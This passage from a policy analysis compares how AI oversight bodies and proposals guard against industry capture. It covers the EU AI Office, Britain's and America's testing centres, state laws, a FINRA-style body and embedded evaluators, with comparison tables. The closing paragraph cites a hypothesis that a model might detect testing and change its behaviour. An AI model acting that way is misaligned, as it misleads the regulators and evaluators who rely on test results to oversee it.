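Some companies got much of what they wanted in these months, including a shorter testing period and a president who answered public alarm with promises instead of rules. But the government also took Anthropic's newest models off the market without publishing a standard or offering an appeal. Informal policy favoured whoever had the president's confidence at the time, sometimes a company and sometimes an official who distrusted a company. In a July article, the Cato Institute (2026) warned that officials could use such powers to retaliate against AI firms.

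None of the episodes meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture. Reporters have evidence that executives tried to change policy, but not that they caused the changes or that the public was worse off. The known cases are probably also unrepresentative. The May calls became public because some officials wanted the order signed and were angry enough to talk. If all the officials had agreed with the callers, the calls might have stayed secret.

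A formal agency would probably have protected Anthropic in June better than it would have protected the public in May. A statute that allowed an agency to withdraw a model could require the agency to give reasons and hear the company's reply. The May decision would be equivalent to an agency head dropping a proposal after a call from the president, and courts rarely force an agency to propose a rule. But the agency's staff would still have written analyses of the proposal, which Congress could demand and the public could request. The White House should have records of its calls, but the public can't request those until at least five years after the president leaves office.

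## The safeguards in existing and proposed AI oversight bodies

An agency that has to give reasons for its decisions can still favour industry if companies can threaten its budget, hire its staff or persuade a president to dismiss its head. AI oversight bodies guard against these pressures to very different degrees, and researchers have tested only some of their safeguards in other industries.

### The European AI Office

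The AI Office has the strongest legal powers, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. It can order companies to reduce their models' risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Companies can challenge the Office's fines in the EU's Court of Justice.

The EU AI Office is funded from the EU budget, so a developer can't reduce its funding by choosing another regulator, but the funding is small. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts it at €46.5 million, less than half of the £100 million with which Britain's AI institute began, and reports that at least two of the office's staff left for that institute in 2025. Only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff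 for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* An office with too few experts will depend on what companies choose to explain, even if it has the legal power to demand any information it wants.

For two years after leaving, EU staff must tell the Commission about new jobs, and for the first year senior officials generally may not lobby former colleagues. Managers must publish their meetings with lobbyists.

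Industry helped shape the code of practice that sets out how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. Independent experts led the drafting and about 1,000 people took part, but developers also had their own workshops. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave developers privileged access. Some separate discussion made sense because developers know best what their tests can measure, and they did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

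Companies had more success in delaying rules. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A year later, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect, six days before the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. Those rules now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The law didn't delay the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the law expanded the office's enforcement role.

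The delay fits the pattern of corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened or postponed. The Commission said the technical standards weren't ready, and companies would have struggled to follow the rules without them. But company employees sat on the committees that were late in writing the standards, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay industry caused and how much was ordinary slowness.

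### Government testing centres in Britain and the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute has more money than the AI Office but no power to demand anything. It belongs to a government department, so ministers can redirect it. In February 2025 they changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Civil servants may need approval for new jobs for up to two years after they leave. The institute publishes some of its test results, but no law requires it to.

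The American centre, CAISSI, has weaker safeguards in almost every respect. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, an odd role for a body that tests industry's products. In May 2026 the centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that it had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

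ABC News reports that the government hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The centre also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. In November, two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that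 the White House could mute findings that embarrass the industry, while others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. Both could happen, since being close to the president may bring the centre more resources but leave it less free to publish.

The secrecy of the government's testing framework also affects competition. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House planned to share the details only with companies that might take part. Smaller laboratories objected, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). A small developer can't prepare for a test it hasn't seen, so a secret voluntary framework can favour large companies much as a licensing requirement can.

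### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers usually have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the elected attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The public can read the developers' safety frameworks but not the incident reports, which the law exempts from public records requests.

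New York's RAISE Act creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which normally charges the firms it supervises for its costs. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature passed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewrite cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Companies had lobbied against the original, but the rewrite had a public justification too, since matching California spares developers from following two sets of rules.

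Illinois goes further than either by requiring independent audits, though these could fail as Gujarat's did if developers choose and pay the auditors.

The original version of SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. The attorney general could have withdrawn a licence from a body that lost its independence from the industry, which is a useful safeguard. But developers would have chosen which body certified their models, so a strict certifier could have lost business to a lenient one, just as a strict bank regulator can lose banks to a lenient one.

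### Protection from dismissal

Congress can probably no longer protect the head of an AI regulator from dismissal by the president. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* to strike down the part of a law that let the president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Court also overruled the 1935 precedent that had supported this restriction.

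The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress likely can't give for-cause removal protection to members of any commission that uses executive power. Executive power includes issuing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them in federal court, and an AI regulator would probably do all three. On the same day it decided *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new agency couldn't claim.

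Congress can still require Senate approval of nominees, set a quorum, or demand more than a simple majority for important votes. If an AI commission had five seats and needed four votes to act, a president could stop it from doing anything by dismissing two members, which would suit a company that wants no rules. If the law instead required four-fifths of the members in office, the three remaining members could still act, but neither rule protects the commission from a president who wants to control it.

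Procedural safeguards are a safer option. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about how agencies make decisions, such as the requirement to invite public comment. A new regulator would therefore differ from the White House mainly in its procedures and records, not in its leaders' independence. The ruling doesn't affect state officials or the EU.

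### A self-regulatory body for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the SEC. It is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members. Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body for AI based on FINRA. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) explains that companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States.

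The Trump administration considered a version of the new AI regulator that would report to the SEC, but its funding and the SEC's exact role were unclear (Claims Journal, 2026). In August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that a draft order to create the regulator had stalled.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives the most detailed design. All frontier developers would have to join the body, and a government agency would approve its rules and could impose its own if the body failed to act. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, as at FINRA, which has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Only the board could remove its members. Thomas argues that since *Slaughter*, a private board is better protected from political control than a federal commission.

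Thomas would fund the body through a charge on companies that supply computing power, within limits set by statute. He expects this to weaken any single developer's leverage, but the effect may be smaller than he expects because Google, Microsoft and Amazon both supply computing power and develop AI models. Still, the companies couldn't withhold a compulsory charge. The charge could also raise enough to hire experts, whom Thomas expects to cost about $1 million a year each, a rate at which CAISI's entire budget would pay for ten.

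The method of choosing governors is a larger weakness. A new independent governor would need majority support from the industry governors as well as from the independent ones. Thomas wants this so that companies will respect the board, but it would also let the industry governors block anyone they expected to be strict. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar worry about "composition drift" at FINRA, in which the interests of public governors gradually change the board's priorities.

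FINRA's record is mixed. A review it commissioned in 2009 found that at least five sources had given it credible warnings between 2003 and 2005 about the financier Allen Stanford, who was running a multibillion-dollar fraud. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 percent of those found another in the industry within a year. The researchers could count these cases only because FINRA publishes its data, which shows the value of its public database. The figures don't show that a government agency would have done better, because they don't compare FINRA's members with similar brokers under another regulator.

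Critics of the conflict of interest include Senator Elizabeth Warren, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis' FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). Others object to private bodies using public power. Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) mentions an earlier Examiner article that called such bodies opaque and unaccountable, but argues that one may suit AI because ordinary rulemaking is too slow. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover FINRA.

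The constitutional position is also uncertain. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before SEC review. The Cato Institute (2026) describes how the SEC gradually took more control of FINRA's rules and decisions. It adds that an AI equivalent could exclude companies from the market if the law required them to join before releasing a model. An AI body that followed FINRA's path would lose some of the political independence that Thomas values but keep the power to shut out rivals.

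Thomas admits that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same advantages, but he says it never has. The PCAOB, which regulates auditors, comes closer to having them than he acknowledges. It collects compulsory fees and can pay more than the civil service, and its five board members may not work in the audit industry while they serve. The evidence for it is also better than for any other self-financing model, though the SEC can replace its members.

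### Ratings, a new agency and the bills before Congress

The White House also considered a voluntary ratings scheme modelled on the Motion Picture Association's film ratings, according to Constantin. Film companies pay a fee for each rating and can release a film without one. A rating tells parents roughly what a film contains, and they can check it by watching the film. AI customers can't easily check a safety rating, so a lenient ratings body could keep its reputation until something went wrong.

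Besides the expert agency that Ramzanali and Lenhart want, Congress could choose among several plans for government testing, some of them from developers. Anthropic suggested a system like the FAA's certification of aircraft. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that a rival plan from OpenAI specified the preemption of state laws far more fully than the test methods, thresholds and assessors the system would depend on. Companies have a clear interest in settling preemption first, because it would remove existing duties at once, while federal testing might take years to build.

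The bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act has some of the same imbalance. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would block state laws on AI development for three years. Large developers would have to publish frameworks explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, and they could owe up to $1 million a day for violations. State attorneys general could enforce the federal standards that replaced their states' frontier laws. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, said the draft would turn the floor on state legislation into a ceiling.

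Another bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers submit advanced systems to a testing programme in the Energy Department before releasing them. Bills that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats are already debating how to set rules quickly in the next Congress.

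### Evaluators inside the companies

Some non-profits now test models inside the companies by agreement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes giving six staff from the non-profit METR access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

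METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest in the Gujarat audits, but METR still depends on the companies for access. Nguyen and colleagues note that companies have granted access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. But a bank can't tell its examiners to leave, whereas no law obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to renew these agreements.

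Nguyen and colleagues propose a single contract covering several years of both funding and model access, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either. They would also bar industry from funding work that defines what counts as safe.

### What each design contains

| Body or proposal | Funding | Rules on staff moves | Disclosure duties | Power to demand information | Exposure to political direction |
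|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | EU budget | Two years' notice of new jobs; one-year lobbying limit for senior staff | Managers publish meetings with lobbyists | Documents and model access | Part of the Commission |
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxes | Approval of some new jobs | None found for test results | None | Ministers direct it |
| CAISSI | Congress, $10 million a year | General federal rules | None found for test results | None | Staff reportedly answer to the White House |
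| California SB 53 | None found | None found | Developers publish frameworks | Incident reports | Elected attorney general enforces it |
| California SB 813 (2025 bill) | None found | None found | None found | Through private certifiers | Attorney general licenses certifiers |
| New York RAISE Act | Department normally charges firms | None found | Developers publish frameworks | Incident reports | Governor picks the department's head |
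| Illinois audit law | None found | None found | None found for full audits | Independent audits | None found |
| FINRA-style body (Thomas) | Charge on computing suppliers | None found | Public comment on some supervisory requests | Audits and tests | Private board under a federal supervisor |
| Voluntary ratings body | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| New expert agency | Congress would decide | Congress would decide | Ordinary agency procedures | Congress would decide | President could dismiss its head |
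| Great American AI Act draft | None found | None found | Developers publish frameworks | Contents of the frameworks | None found |
| Embedded evaluators | METR takes no company payment; none found for the others | None found | Reports, with company redactions | Only by agreement | No direct control |

The most common gap is in rules on staff moving between oversight bodies and developers. Even Thomas's detailed plan for the FINRA-style body, which would have developers lend it employees, doesn't include a cooling-off period. Nguyen and colleagues do call for conflict-of-interest rules that would make evaluation a career rather than a step toward a job at a developer.

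### Tested and assumed safeguards

In the next table, "tested" means researchers found benefits from a similar safeguard in other fields, though never in AI. "Assumed" means the safeguard is plausible but lacks such evidence, and "warning" means a similar arrangement was associated with weaker oversight. The ratings are judgements, and the studies behind them vary in strength.

| Design | Funding | Job rules | Disclosure and checking |
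|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Tested: firms can't switch regulator | Tested: one-year limit | Assumed: enough experts to use its powers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Assumed | Assumed | Warning: developers can refuse tests |
| CAISSI | Assumed | Tested, but staff can avoid a salary threshold | Warning: voluntary tests and unpublished results |
| California and New York laws | Assumed | None found | Assumed: someone will read and act on the frameworks |
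| Illinois audit law | None found | None found | Tested only if developers don't choose the auditors |
| SB 813 | Warning: developers choose the certifier | None found | Assumed |
| FINRA-style body | Tested: compulsory charge and membership | None found | Assumed: independent governors resist industry |
| Voluntary ratings body | Warning if developers pay for ratings | None found | Warning: no penalties |
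| Embedded evaluators | Assumed | None found | Warning: companies control access |

Of these bodies, the EU AI Office is the best protected against capture, mainly because companies can't avoid its oversight without leaving the European market. But its one-year post-employment limit covers only senior officials, and most of the evidence for such limits concerns SEC lawyers. Its published meeting lists deserve little weight, given the Federal Reserve's experience with meeting logs.

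The second table omits a new expert agency and the Great American AI Act draft because too many of their terms are undecided. An agency could adopt every tested safeguard or none. The draft's daily fines would be stronger penalties than those in any voluntary scheme, but published frameworks still depend on companies to describe their own risks.

The designs also omit two of the safeguards with the best evidence. Neither Thomas nor Nguyen and colleagues propose the Gujarat researchers' method of assigning evaluators by lottery and repeating a random sample of their tests. Neither would fund an advocate with the right to see the evidence and appeal, although Nguyen and colleagues come close by reserving seats for public interest groups and protecting money for assessments of privacy and other rights.

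All these safeguards also depend on tests revealing how a model behaves in use. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure can solve the problem when a company hides a simple system behind trade secrets, as with software that predicts reoffending. Disclosure is less useful when a model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour, because the results would then mislead even a regulator with complete access to them. This pattern rests on Rost's own judgements of six oversight arrangements, and he offers it as a hypothesis. If he is right, even an agency free of industry influence could approve a dangerous model, and the evidence from banks, factories and electricity companies would be a poor guide to how much an AI regulator could achieve.
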